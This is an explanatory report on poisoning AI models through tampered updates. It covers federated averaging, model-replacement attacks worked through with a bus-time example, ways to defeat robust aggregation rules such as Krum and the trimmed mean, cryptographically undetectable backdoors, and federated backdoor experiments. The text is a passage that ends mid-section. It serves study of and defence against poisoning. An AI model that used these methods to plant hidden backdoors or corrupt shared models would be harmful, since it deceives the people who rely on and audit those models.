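# Model poisoning through insecure updates: how tampered parameters enter AI models and what they do

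## What a model update is, and how poisoning it differs from poisoning data

Model poisoning is the deliberate alteration of an AI model's parameters, or of the updates that change them, so that the model behaves differently. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its output from any input. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand of them, and a large language model has billions. Data poisoning, an older attack also studied in adversarial machine learning, corrupts the examples that a model learns from. Both attacks can make a model misbehave, but they require different access, and a defence against one may not stop the other. For instance, a filter on training data will not detect a parameter that someone overwrote after training.

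### Gradient steps and federated averaging

Training works by small corrections. Take a model with a single parameter, w, which an app uses to predict how many minutes a certain bus trip takes. Suppose w is 20 and a passenger's phone records a trip of 40 minutes. A loss function turns the error into a quantity to minimise. A common choice is half the squared error, (w − y)²/2, where y is the recorded time. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes, which here is w − y, or −20. A gradient step moves the parameter a short way against the slope:

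new w = old w − η × gradient

The learning rate η is a small number that the developer chooses. With η = 0.1, the step changes w from 20 to 22. Training a real network adjusts all its parameters at once in the same way, usually averaging over a batch of examples.

In this report, an update is any change sent to a model's parameters. It can be a gradient (−20), a difference between two versions (+2), a full replacement file (22) or an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model to change its behaviour.

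Updates travel between strangers most openly in federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed as a way to train on phones without collecting what is on them. Each participating device, or client, computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a central server. The server combines the updates it receives and sends the new model out for another round. The formula for combining them is the aggregation rule. In federated averaging, the rule that McMahan and colleagues introduced, each client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

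w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here w is the old model and w′ the new one, Δₖ is the change that client k sends, nₖ is the number of examples client k holds, and n is the total across the clients in that round. In the 2016 paper, the server averages the clients' finished models instead of their changes, which gives the same result because the weights nₖ/n add up to one.

Suppose three phones take part in the bus model. Phone A holds 100 trips of 40 minutes, phone B holds 300 trips of 10 minutes, and phone C holds 600 trips of 30 minutes. Starting from w = 20, one gradient step on each phone gives changes of +2, −1 and +1. The server computes 20 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 20.5. (Real clients usually make several passes over their data before they reply. McMahan and colleagues found that this kind of averaging cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.)

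The formula uses Δₖ regardless of how the client produced it. The server never receives the trips, so it cannot recompute Δₖ or check the count nₖ.

### Where updates enter a model

An update channel is the route by which an update reaches a model, together with the software, accounts and checks along it. A model can receive updates through several channels over time.

The client-to-server channel of federated learning is the most exposed, since every client that the server selects for a round can change the model. McMahan and colleagues, who proposed the original design, noted that averaging doesn't need the sender's identity, so clients could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, which would make them harder to trace. They named corrupted updates as a practical problem but left it outside the scope of their paper. Ten years later, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated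 Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) listed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities, and found no security guarantee against poisoning for 11 of them. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offered robust aggregation, a way of combining updates that is designed to limit the influence of a minority of bad ones. The list covers only what the software provides, and operators may well add their own checks. Some platforms also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update to the server. This protects clients' privacy but also stops the server from inspecting any one client's update.

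Large models train on many machines at once. Each machine computes gradients on its share of a batch, and the machines then exchange and average them, so any machine in the job can change the model through the gradients it sends. The arithmetic resembles federated averaging with one operator owning all the clients. The usual controls restrict who may join the cluster, but the averaging step does not check the gradients that members send. Trusting those gradients is reasonable inside one company's data centre, but much less so when volunteers or several firms lend the machines.

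The developer saves the parameters in a file called a checkpoint, at intervals during training and when it ends, and copies it to the inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. The people and programs that run deployment can write to this channel, and so can anyone who takes over their accounts. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short threat description from the American research organisation, lists insiders, stolen credentials, misconfigured systems, weak isolation and tampered packaging among the ways in. *3. Development-time threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, recommends recording a checksum of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment and at each later update. Most developers may not follow this advice. A checksum is a short value computed from a file,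 which in practice changes if anything in the file does. A match shows that the server holds the approved file, but not whether someone tampered with the parameters before approval.

Many organisations do not train their own models but download them from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts checkpoints, adapters and their later versions. The publisher of a model can change it there, as can anyone who obtains the publisher's credentials. Hubs and users commonly scan files for malicious code. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) accept that such scanning helps with some supply-chain risks but hold that finding a poisoned model requires new methods. The downloader is also poorly placed to prevent poisoning because, as OWASP observes, parameters have to be protected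 when an attacker would change them, which is before the download. OWASP also counts format-conversion services and the merging of adapters from different sources as points where a model passes from one party's control to another's.

Finally, makers of phones, cars and cameras send models to devices already in use, generally inside a software update. Devices normally verify a digital signature on the whole package, as they would for other software. The maker's release staff can write to this channel, and so can anyone who gets hold of the maker's signing key. The channel carries little traffic compared with the exchange of gradients in a cluster, but one bad release can reach every device that accepts it. Federated learning has a similar channel, through which the server sends each round's new model back to the clients.

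### What each attacker controls

Data poisoning and model poisoning differ most clearly in what the attacker controls. A data poisoner controls some of the training examples and relies on ordinary training to turn them into a bad model. A model poisoner controls parameters, or updates to them, so does not need to tamper with examples.

To compare the two attacks in the bus model, suppose an attacker controls phone A and wants the app to predict 50 minutes. To poison the data, the attacker plants false trips on the phone and lets the app's own training code run. Only trips longer than the current prediction of 20 minutes raise w. If the app rejects any trip over 100 minutes, the most the attacker can do is make all 100 records read 100 minutes. The gradient is then −80, phone A sends a change of +8, and the new model is 20 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 21.1. Repeating the attack raises w further, but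 the honest phones pull it back harder as it rises, so it settles at 31 and never reaches 50. Without any attack, it would settle at 25.

To poison the model instead, the same attacker leaves the trips alone and edits the message. The other two phones contribute +0.3 between them, so the attacker needs 0.1 × Δ + 0.3 = 30 and sends a change of 297. This attack, which researchers call model replacement, moves the model to 50 in a single round. An attacker who knew nothing about the other phones could send 300 and land on 50.3, which is close enough. An attacker with write access to the server's checkpoint can set the value to 50 directly.

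Much of the gap arises because the server accepts changes of any size. If the server cut every change down to at most 10 in either direction, the model poisoner could send +10 every round, and w would settle at about 34, against 31 for the data poisoner. The example also understates what data poisoners can do, since in a real network they can choose the inputs as well as the labels and have many more parameters to influence. Establishing how much of the model poisoner's advantage remains in general requires a proof.

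Some attacks use control over both the training data and the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify the TrojNN attack as model poisoning, though its designers worked out a trigger from a finished network and then retrained the network on data containing that trigger. Many federated attacks likewise begin with doctored examples on the attacker's own device. The classification depends on whether the attacker could change only the examples. Someone who controls the device can train on bad data, multiply the resulting update by ten and send that, or alter the update without using bad data at all.

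### Aims

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. Chen and colleagues call this a Byzantine attack, after an older computing term. A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. Vassilev and colleagues class the same aim as a breakdown of availability, since a model that is wrong everywhere is useless. The one-parameter bus model can suffer only this kind of damage, because changing w changes every prediction.

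A targeted error makes the model answer wrongly on a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand, such as one bus route on weekday mornings. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Backdoors are more flexible than targeted errors because the attacker can add the trigger to any convenient input. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

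A second parameter is enough to give the bus model a backdoor. Let the prediction be w + v·z, where z is 1 if the trip's record contains a certain odd code and 0 otherwise. If an attacker sets v to 1,000, predictions for ordinary trips don't change, so a test on ordinary trips finds nothing. Further training on ordinary trips doesn't remove the backdoor either, because the gradient for v is the error multiplied by z, and z is zero for those trips. In real networks, however, most parameters affect predictions on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors planted through federated updates fade unless the attacker's clients keep taking part, and that they last longer in the parameters the model uses least, which are roughly like v.

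### Official definitions

Official and semi-official texts define model poisoning differently, and some are internally inconsistent. The NIST taxonomy comes closest to distinguishing attacks by what the attacker controls. It ties data poisoning to "training data control" and model poisoning to "model control", which covers both inserting a trigger into a model and sending malicious updates in federated learning. But its glossary entry for poisoning attacks defines model poisoning more broadly, as modifying the training process. Its passages on supply chains also count a supplier adding malicious code to a model as model poisoning, even though such code could run on the user's computer without changing any parameters.

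The EU AI Act uses the term "model poisoning" more narrowly. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical solutions for high-risk AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures against attacks on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". That plainly covers a poisoned checkpoint that a developer downloads and trains further. Read literally, it does not cover a federated client's update, which is not a pre-trained component, or a finished model that someone overwrites on its server, which is no longer in training. The Act still addresses these attacks, though not under that name, because the same paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their outputs. These requirements are not yet binding. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending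 regulation of July 2026 moved the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

OWASP lists the two attacks as one item among its ten main risks for applications built on large language models. That entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, defines data poisoning but not model poisoning. On models, it mainly warns that files from shared repositories can carry malware that runs on loading. It mentions federated learning only once, oddly recommending it as a technique for testing robustness. The 2026 edition still covers both attacks in one entry and, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), extends it to the subversion of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. OWASP's separate guidance on development-time threats instead uses "broad model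 poisoning" as an umbrella term that includes data poisoning.

RAND uses the term "model manipulation" rather than poisoning. The term covers altering, replacing or stealing a pretrained model, and the malicious change can be in the weights, the architecture, the configuration or the environment in which the model runs. Including theft seems inconsistent with the page's subtitle, which is about directly altering parameters or architecture, because copying a model doesn't change the owner's parameters.

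These differences affect how incidents are counted. RAND counts a stolen checkpoint as model manipulation, and NIST may count a model file that installs malware as model poisoning, even if no parameter has changed. This report therefore uses narrower definitions from here on. Data poisoning means corrupting training examples so that ordinary training produces a bad model. Model poisoning means directly altering parameters, or updates to them, at any point from the first gradient to the copy on a user's device. Stolen credentials or an open server would give an attacker the access needed for tampering, but they count as model poisoning only once somebody uses them to change the parameters. The same applies to malicious code in a model file.

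## What theory proves about an attacker who controls updates

In the bus model, a phone with a tenth of the weight moved the prediction to 50 minutes by sending a change of 297. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single Byzantine participant can carry out this attack on a model of any size if the server adds up the updates with fixed weights.

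### Linear aggregation rules

Let n be the number of clients (in the formula for federated averaging it was the number of examples), and let Vᵢ be the update from client i, a list with one number per parameter. A linear rule computes

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where the server fixes the weights λᵢ in advance and none of them is zero. Federated averaging is linear, and so is the averaging of gradients inside a data centre. Suppose client n is malicious and wants the server to apply some update U. It sends

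Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything cancels except U. The change of 297 in the bus model came from this formula, with U = 30.

A small weight does not protect the server, because the attacker divides its message by that weight. With a million equally weighted clients, the message is about a million times larger than U. A limit on the size of updates would stop that message, but a rule with such a limit is no longer linear, so the result does not apply to it. The server could also set the attacker's weight to zero if it knew which client to exclude.

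The formula contains every other client's update, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows them all. A real client normally sees only its own update. It can ignore the others and miss its target slightly, as with the 50.3 minutes in the bus model, or it can estimate them. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) built an attack that uses only what the server sends out. The attacker calculates the sum of all the updates in a round from the change between two successive models, subtracts its own, and assumes the other clients' total will be roughly the same in the next round. For convex losses and a small enough learning rate, the paper proves that this steers the model all the way to the attacker's target. The attacker must receive the model in consecutive rounds, which may not happen if it is a phone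 that the server selects only occasionally.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The best-known robust rules are nonlinear. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions of two that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values that clients sent for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values, dropping the same fixed share from each end, and averages the rest.

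Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's whole update. If the server expects up to f malicious clients, it gives each update a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ

The update with the lowest score becomes the output. The guarantee requires the number of clients, n, to exceed 2f + 2, where f is the number of attackers, so it takes at least seven clients to tolerate two attackers and nine to tolerate three.

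Two attackers can together defeat a simpler rule than Krum, one that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter. One attacker sends 100, which pulls the mean far from the honest values, and the other sends the resulting mean of all seven values, about 17.5. The value at the mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server selects 17.5. Krum scores each client's value only against its near neighbours, so the 100 no longer helps the attackers.

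This example uses the same honest values, whose mean is 1.04, to show how the rules behave when two attackers send identical numbers. The trimmed mean here drops two values at each end.

| Rule | Both attackers send 10 | Both attackers send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.60 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under the crude attack, all three robust rules stay within 0.06 of the honest mean, while the plain mean more than triples. Krum scores each value of 10 at about 157 and each value of 1.0 at 0.02.

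The second attack uses a value that an honest client also sent, so inspecting the values could not single it out. The seven values in order are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Dropping two at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.967, which is 0.073 below the honest mean. Krum does worse and outputs 0.9, because the three clients at 0.9 are each other's nearest neighbours and have the lowest score, 0.01. The plain mean is 1.0, closer to the honest mean than either. Robust rules guard against extreme values, but in doing so they discard honest values that would have diluted a small manipulation.

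Krum guarantees that its average output points in broadly the same direction as the true gradient, so that training still reduces the loss. Besides the condition on n, this requires the honest updates' typical distance from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, to be less than the length of that gradient. For seven clients, two of them attackers, the factor is about 7.3, so the honest noise may be at most 14% of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples. But the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, and the noise generally doesn't, so the condition tends to fail late in training. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that attackers can then make Krum return a small multiple of the honest mean with its sign reversed, which moves the model towards higher loss.

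*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't require the noise condition, for a slightly adapted Krum and any f below n/2. The squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. For seven clients and two attackers, the multiple is 10, which allows an error of about 0.32 in the example, where the actual error was 0.14.

### Small shifts across a million parameters

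An error of 0.073 may be harmless in one parameter, but an attacker can introduce an error of that size into every parameter of a million-parameter model, choosing each direction so that the shift raises the loss slightly. By the Pythagorean theorem, the total distance between the result and the honest mean is then 0.073 × √1,000,000, or about 73, although no parameter has moved by more than 0.073. The next round can add more shifts in the same direction.

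Rules that compare whole updates have a further weakness, which El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault identified in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Honest clients' updates differ slightly in every parameter, and over d parameters these differences add up to a distance that grows with √d. An attacker can shift a single parameter by that whole distance.

Suppose five honest updates vary independently around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of a million parameters. The squared distance between any two of them is then about 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000. Two attackers both send the honest mean with 100 added to one parameter. Their squared distance to each honest update is about 10,000 from the honest variation plus 10,000 from the altered parameter, which is also 20,000. The malicious updates are therefore about as far from the honest ones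 as the honest ones are from each other. Because the two malicious updates are identical, the distance between them is zero, so each gets a Krum score of about 40,000, compared with 60,000 for an honest update, and Krum selects one of them. The altered parameter is then off by 100, which is a thousand times the standard deviation among honest updates.

This doesn't contradict the proofs that training converges. A neural network's loss has many points where the gradient vanishes, and some of them correspond to bad models. A convergence proof shows that training settles at such a point, but not that the point is good, which is why El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that convergence is not enough. Their remedy, Bulyan, uses a method such as Krum to select a group of updates, then averages the values nearest the group's median for each parameter. This reduces the attacker's leeway in any one parameter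 to the order of 1/√d. But Bulyan has a stricter condition, n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating two attackers takes 11 clients instead of seven.

### Differences between honest clients

How much damage remains under the best possible rule depends on why honest clients disagree. If they all draw examples from the same source, they disagree only by chance, and more data helps. Yin and colleagues studied this case. With n clients holding m examples each, of whom a share α is malicious, they showed that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

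α/√m + 1/√(nm)

at least when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median does too when each client has enough examples relative to the number of clients. Leaving constants aside, take 100 clients with 400 examples each, 10 of them malicious. Both terms are then 0.005, so the attackers roughly double the error that chance alone would cause. Quadrupling every client's data would halve both terms, while recruiting more clients would shrink only the second.

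Real clients' data differ for reasons other than chance. For example, phones in two cities record different bus trips, and hospitals treat different patients. The server then cannot tell a malicious client from an unusual one, even with more data.

To see why, suppose there are ten clients, two of whom may be malicious, and eight report a value of 0 while two report 10. If the two that reported 10 are malicious, the honest clients all agree on 0, and a good rule should output 0. But the malicious clients could instead be among the eight that reported 0. The honest clients are then six at 0 and two at 10, with a mean of 2.5. The server receives identical messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. If it outputs 0, it is wrong by 2.5 in the second case, which is a quarter of the gap between the honest clients' values.

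Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) generalised this, showing that no aggregation rule can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between honest clients, and that no guarantee is possible when half or more of the clients are malicious. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues found a similar lower bound on the training loss, of the order of (f/n) · ζ²/μ. Here ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The lower bound applies to any method that learns from gradients, however long it trains.

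### Whether model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning

A model poisoner is at least as powerful as a data poisoner, because it can train on bad data and send the resulting update. Whether it is more powerful depends on the kind of model, the aggregation rule and the measure of harm.

The best case for equality is the theorem that gave the 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues its title. It concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model and the server keeps a shared one. Training minimises

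Σₖ Lₖ(θₖ) + λ Σₖ ‖ρ − θₖ‖²

Here θₖ is client k's own model, Lₖ is the loss on its own data, ρ is the shared model, and λ sets how strongly the penalty term pulls θₖ and ρ together. In each round, client k reports the gradient of its penalty term, 2λ(ρ − θₖ), and the server sums these gradients. According to the theorem, an attacker can steer ρ to a chosen target by sending false gradients if and only if some set of false training examples would bring ρ as close to that target as the attacker likes.

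The result assumes that the losses are convex, the learning rate is constant, and the false gradients converge. The system must also have a property that the paper calls local PAC* learning, which means that a client that supplies enough honest examples ends up with the model it prefers, whatever the others submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression have this property.

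The proof converts the false gradient into a false model and then into false data. In the bus model with λ = 1, suppose phones B and C have so many trips that their own models stay at 10 and 30, and the attacker on phone A wants the shared model at 50. At 50, B and C report gradients of 2 × 40 and 2 × 20, which total 120, so an attacker who sends false gradients must eventually send −120 to hold the model in place. An honest phone would report −120 if its own model were 110, since 2 × (50 − 110) = −120. The attacker can therefore fill phone A with trips of 110 minutes and let the app's own code run. The shared model settles at (10 + 30 + 110)/3 = 50.

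The theorem assumes that nothing checks the data. The app's earlier limit of 100 minutes, for example, would reject these trips. The theorem also compares only the final models that the two attacks produce, not how quickly they produce them, and a model poisoner may need only one round.

The false data can also be conspicuous. For linear regression, a single example is enough, but its inputs must grow in proportion to the number of clients and its label with the square of that number, so a simple outlier test could catch it. An attacker can spread the attack over ordinary-looking examples instead, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of clients. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues needed 2,000 crafted images to attack a system with 60,000 honest ones. A small change to the penalty, using the distance between the models instead of its square,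 limits each client's influence. This change stopped the gradient version of the attack in their tests.

The theorem generally does not apply to deep networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so there is no single preferred model for a client to recover. The theorem still applies if only the last layer is trained, provided the attacker can produce inputs with any internal representation it needs.

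Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether data poisoning could match gradient attacks on whole networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker contribute between 1% and 48% of each batch. The attacker first worked out a malicious gradient, then adjusted the pixels of a poisoned image to bring its gradient as close as possible to the malicious one. The match may not be close, because each image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so most gradients correspond to no image.

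When the attacker could send gradients directly and the server averaged them, 1% of the batch was enough to cut accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. This worked both with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes the kind of gradient step described earlier, and with Adam, a common method that rescales each step. Poisoned images were less reliable. Two of the three attacks they converted only slowed training slightly at 1%. The third, which shifts the honest average by a modest multiple of its spread, made three of four SGD runs diverge with 1% poisoned images. Against Adam it failed to destroy the model. Even when a fifth of each batch was poisoned, the best accuracy fell only from 67% to about 62%, though training took 22 epochs to reach it instead of four. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

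Poisoned images can therefore ruin a deep network, which had been in doubt, but they do so less often than false gradients. A data poisoner usually plants examples once, but the attacker in these experiments knew the current parameters and crafted new images at every step. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now. The attack also weakened when they required the poisoned images to stay close to real photographs, and it needed a larger share of the batch against a vision transformer, a more recent type of network.

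With robust aggregation, whether an attacker who controls updates can do more harm than one who only poisons data depends on how harm is measured. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the lower bound of (f/n) · ζ²/μ applies even when attackers can only poison data. They also proved that a version of the trimmed mean, combined with momentum (averaging each client's gradients over time), reaches the same order of error against attackers who may send anything. For the class of losses they studied, which includes some non-convex ones, the worst-case damage to the training loss from model poisoning is therefore at most a constant factor greater than from data poisoning.

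But a model also has to work on new inputs, and it may do badly on them if it is very sensitive to single training examples. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved that false updates can increase this sensitivity more than poisoned data can. They studied a rule that averages the n − f updates that agree best, where f of the n clients are malicious, and measured how much the trained model can change when one honest training example changes. Data poisoning adds a term of order f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. When a third or more of the clients are malicious, false updates add a term of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)). With 15 clients, ignoring constants, the second term is twice the first for five attackers and about three times the first for seven.

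Model poisoners can do more harm than data poisoners partly because they can react during training. In the proof, the malicious clients watch the honest clients' messages and start pushing the model the opposite way if a single honest example changes. Data poisoners who chose their examples beforehand cannot switch like this, and the steepness of the loss limits the size of their gradients. The proof uses a specially constructed worst case. In a simulation of that case with 15 clients, false updates did more harm than poisoned data at every number of attackers from one to seven. When attackers make up less than a third of the clients, nobody has proved whether the gap in harm is more than a constant factor.

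In practice, the model poisoner's clearest advantages are speed, freedom from checks on data and the ability to react. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a client show that its update came from data it had committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A model poisoner could then attack only by poisoning its data, which robust aggregation would still have to handle.

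### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that trains a model for a customer controls every parameter, and no aggregation rule limits how it can change them. The customer can only examine the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no examination is sufficient to detect a backdoor.

Their backdoor relies on a secret key instead of a fixed trigger such as an odd code. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the model's answer flips. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves loans, and the trainer sells applicants small edits to their forms that guarantee approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the tampered model from one trained honestly. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than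 some power of the model's size. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for an examiner who has the full description of the model, including the parameters.

The black-box result applies to every classifier and relies on digital signatures, which device makers also use to protect software updates. The attacker adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, form a valid signature on the rest, and flips the model's answer if they do. If the signature scheme is secure, forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, so the examiner cannot find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ. Accuracy on test data is therefore no evidence against such a backdoor. Someone who has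 seen several doctored inputs also cannot make a new one.

An examiner who reads the parameters might notice the signature checker. For the white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore used models that normally contain many random numbers. In the random Fourier features method, the developer draws random vectors, computes cosines from the input and these vectors, and trains only a final linear layer on the cosines. The attacker uses the right data and training procedure but draws the vectors from a rigged distribution. Each vector is aligned with a secret direction so that adding that direction to an input approximately negates every cosine, which flips the answer.

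Distinguishing the rigged vectors from random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have good reason to think this is hard, because an efficient solution would also solve even the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which nobody has managed to do efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a simple type of artificial neuron. That construction assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, an assumption based on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

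These theorems rest on unproven assumptions, as nearly all of cryptography does. They establish white-box undetectability for only two simple families of models, not for deep networks trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) studies larger models, but only obfuscated ones, whose developer has deliberately scrambled how they work. A backdoor that an ordinary attacker plants may still be easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would usually fail their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical tests pick up traces of the poisoned examples. Controlling the parameters therefore seems to let an attacker hide a backdoor better than controlling the data does.

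### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor might still disable it. One way is to train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoor can survive this. As with the parameter v in the bus model, ordinary examples may produce no gradient that would change it. Whether the two white-box backdoors can also be made to survive further training is an open question. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers can destroy a delicate trigger. However, this requires a limit on the trigger's size, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that withstands it. The customer could also demand proof that the training was done correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the computation.

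In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that removal works in some cases. Their method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (results wrap around at n, as hours do on a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, then use P to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three calls goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. A majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right, even if nobody knows which inputs P gets wrong.

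Like P, a backdoored model is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. The defender can avoid giving the model a suspicious input by querying it on several random inputs whose correct answers together determine the answer for the suspicious one. Each random input looks ordinary, so it is unlikely to trigger the backdoor. Adding noise to the suspicious input doesn't give this protection, because all the queries stay close to that input, and the attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

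The method needs a known mathematical relation between the correct answers to different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that it works when the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For yes-or-no inputs, the method can produce an entire clean model when the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender can check any assumption the method makes about the suspect model, and never needs to see the model's parameters. But they also showed that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody knows such a relation for recognising photographs or continuing a text.

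The 2024 paper also describes a different model of the problem, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, in which the attacker can choose the data distribution but not the input the defender must get right. In this model too, defence is possible for some classes of functions and impossible for others.

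## Experiments that plant a backdoor through federated learning

Blanchard and colleagues had proved by 2017 that one client can dictate the result of a linear average, but they were mainly concerned with attackers who stop training from converging. In 2018 two research groups used the same arithmetic to change a model's answers on a few inputs while keeping it good at its ordinary task. An operator who monitored only overall accuracy would not notice the change.

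### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used model replacement to plant backdoors. They considered a server that adds up the changes from the clients selected for a round and applies a fixed fraction of the total:

w′ = w + (s/n) · Σₖ Δₖ

Here n is the number of clients in the whole system, and s is the server learning rate, which the operator chooses. With 100 clients and s set to 1, each change is divided by 100, even if only ten clients take part in the round.

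The attacker first trains a backdoored model, X, on its own device. It starts from the current model w and mixes backdoor examples with ordinary ones, so that X does well on both. An honest client would then send X − w, and the server would apply a hundredth of it. The attacker sends this instead:

Δ = (n/s) · (X − w) = 100 · (X − w)

The server divides by 100, which leaves

w′ = X + (1/100) · (sum of the honest changes)

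Suppose the bus model has 100 phones and predicts 25 minutes, and the attacker wants it to predict 50. The attacker sends a change of 100 × (50 − 25) = 2,500. If the changes from the other nine phones in the round add up to 2, the new prediction is 25 + (2,500 + 2) / 100 = 50.02.

The honest remainder is small near convergence because the clients' changes then largely cancel. In the earlier example, the three phones have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. When w is 0, they send changes of +4, +1 and +3, and the weighted sum is 2.5. When w is 25, where training settles, they still send +1.5, −1.5 and +0.5, but the weighted sum is zero. The clients' weighted gradients cancel in the same way at any minimum of the shared loss, though only approximately in practice, since the server receives updates from a sample of clients in each round.

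The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the other participants send. It does need the factor n/s, but it can find a workable value by raising the factor each round and checking whether the returned model contains the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors somewhat below 100 also worked, and that larger ones did not break the model.

### The first image and next-word experiments

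For their image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs unevenly among 100 simulated clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. Each trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, so an unedited photograph can activate the backdoor. One malicious client, selected for one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The rate then declined gradually. An attacker who trained on the same doctored data but did not scale the update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

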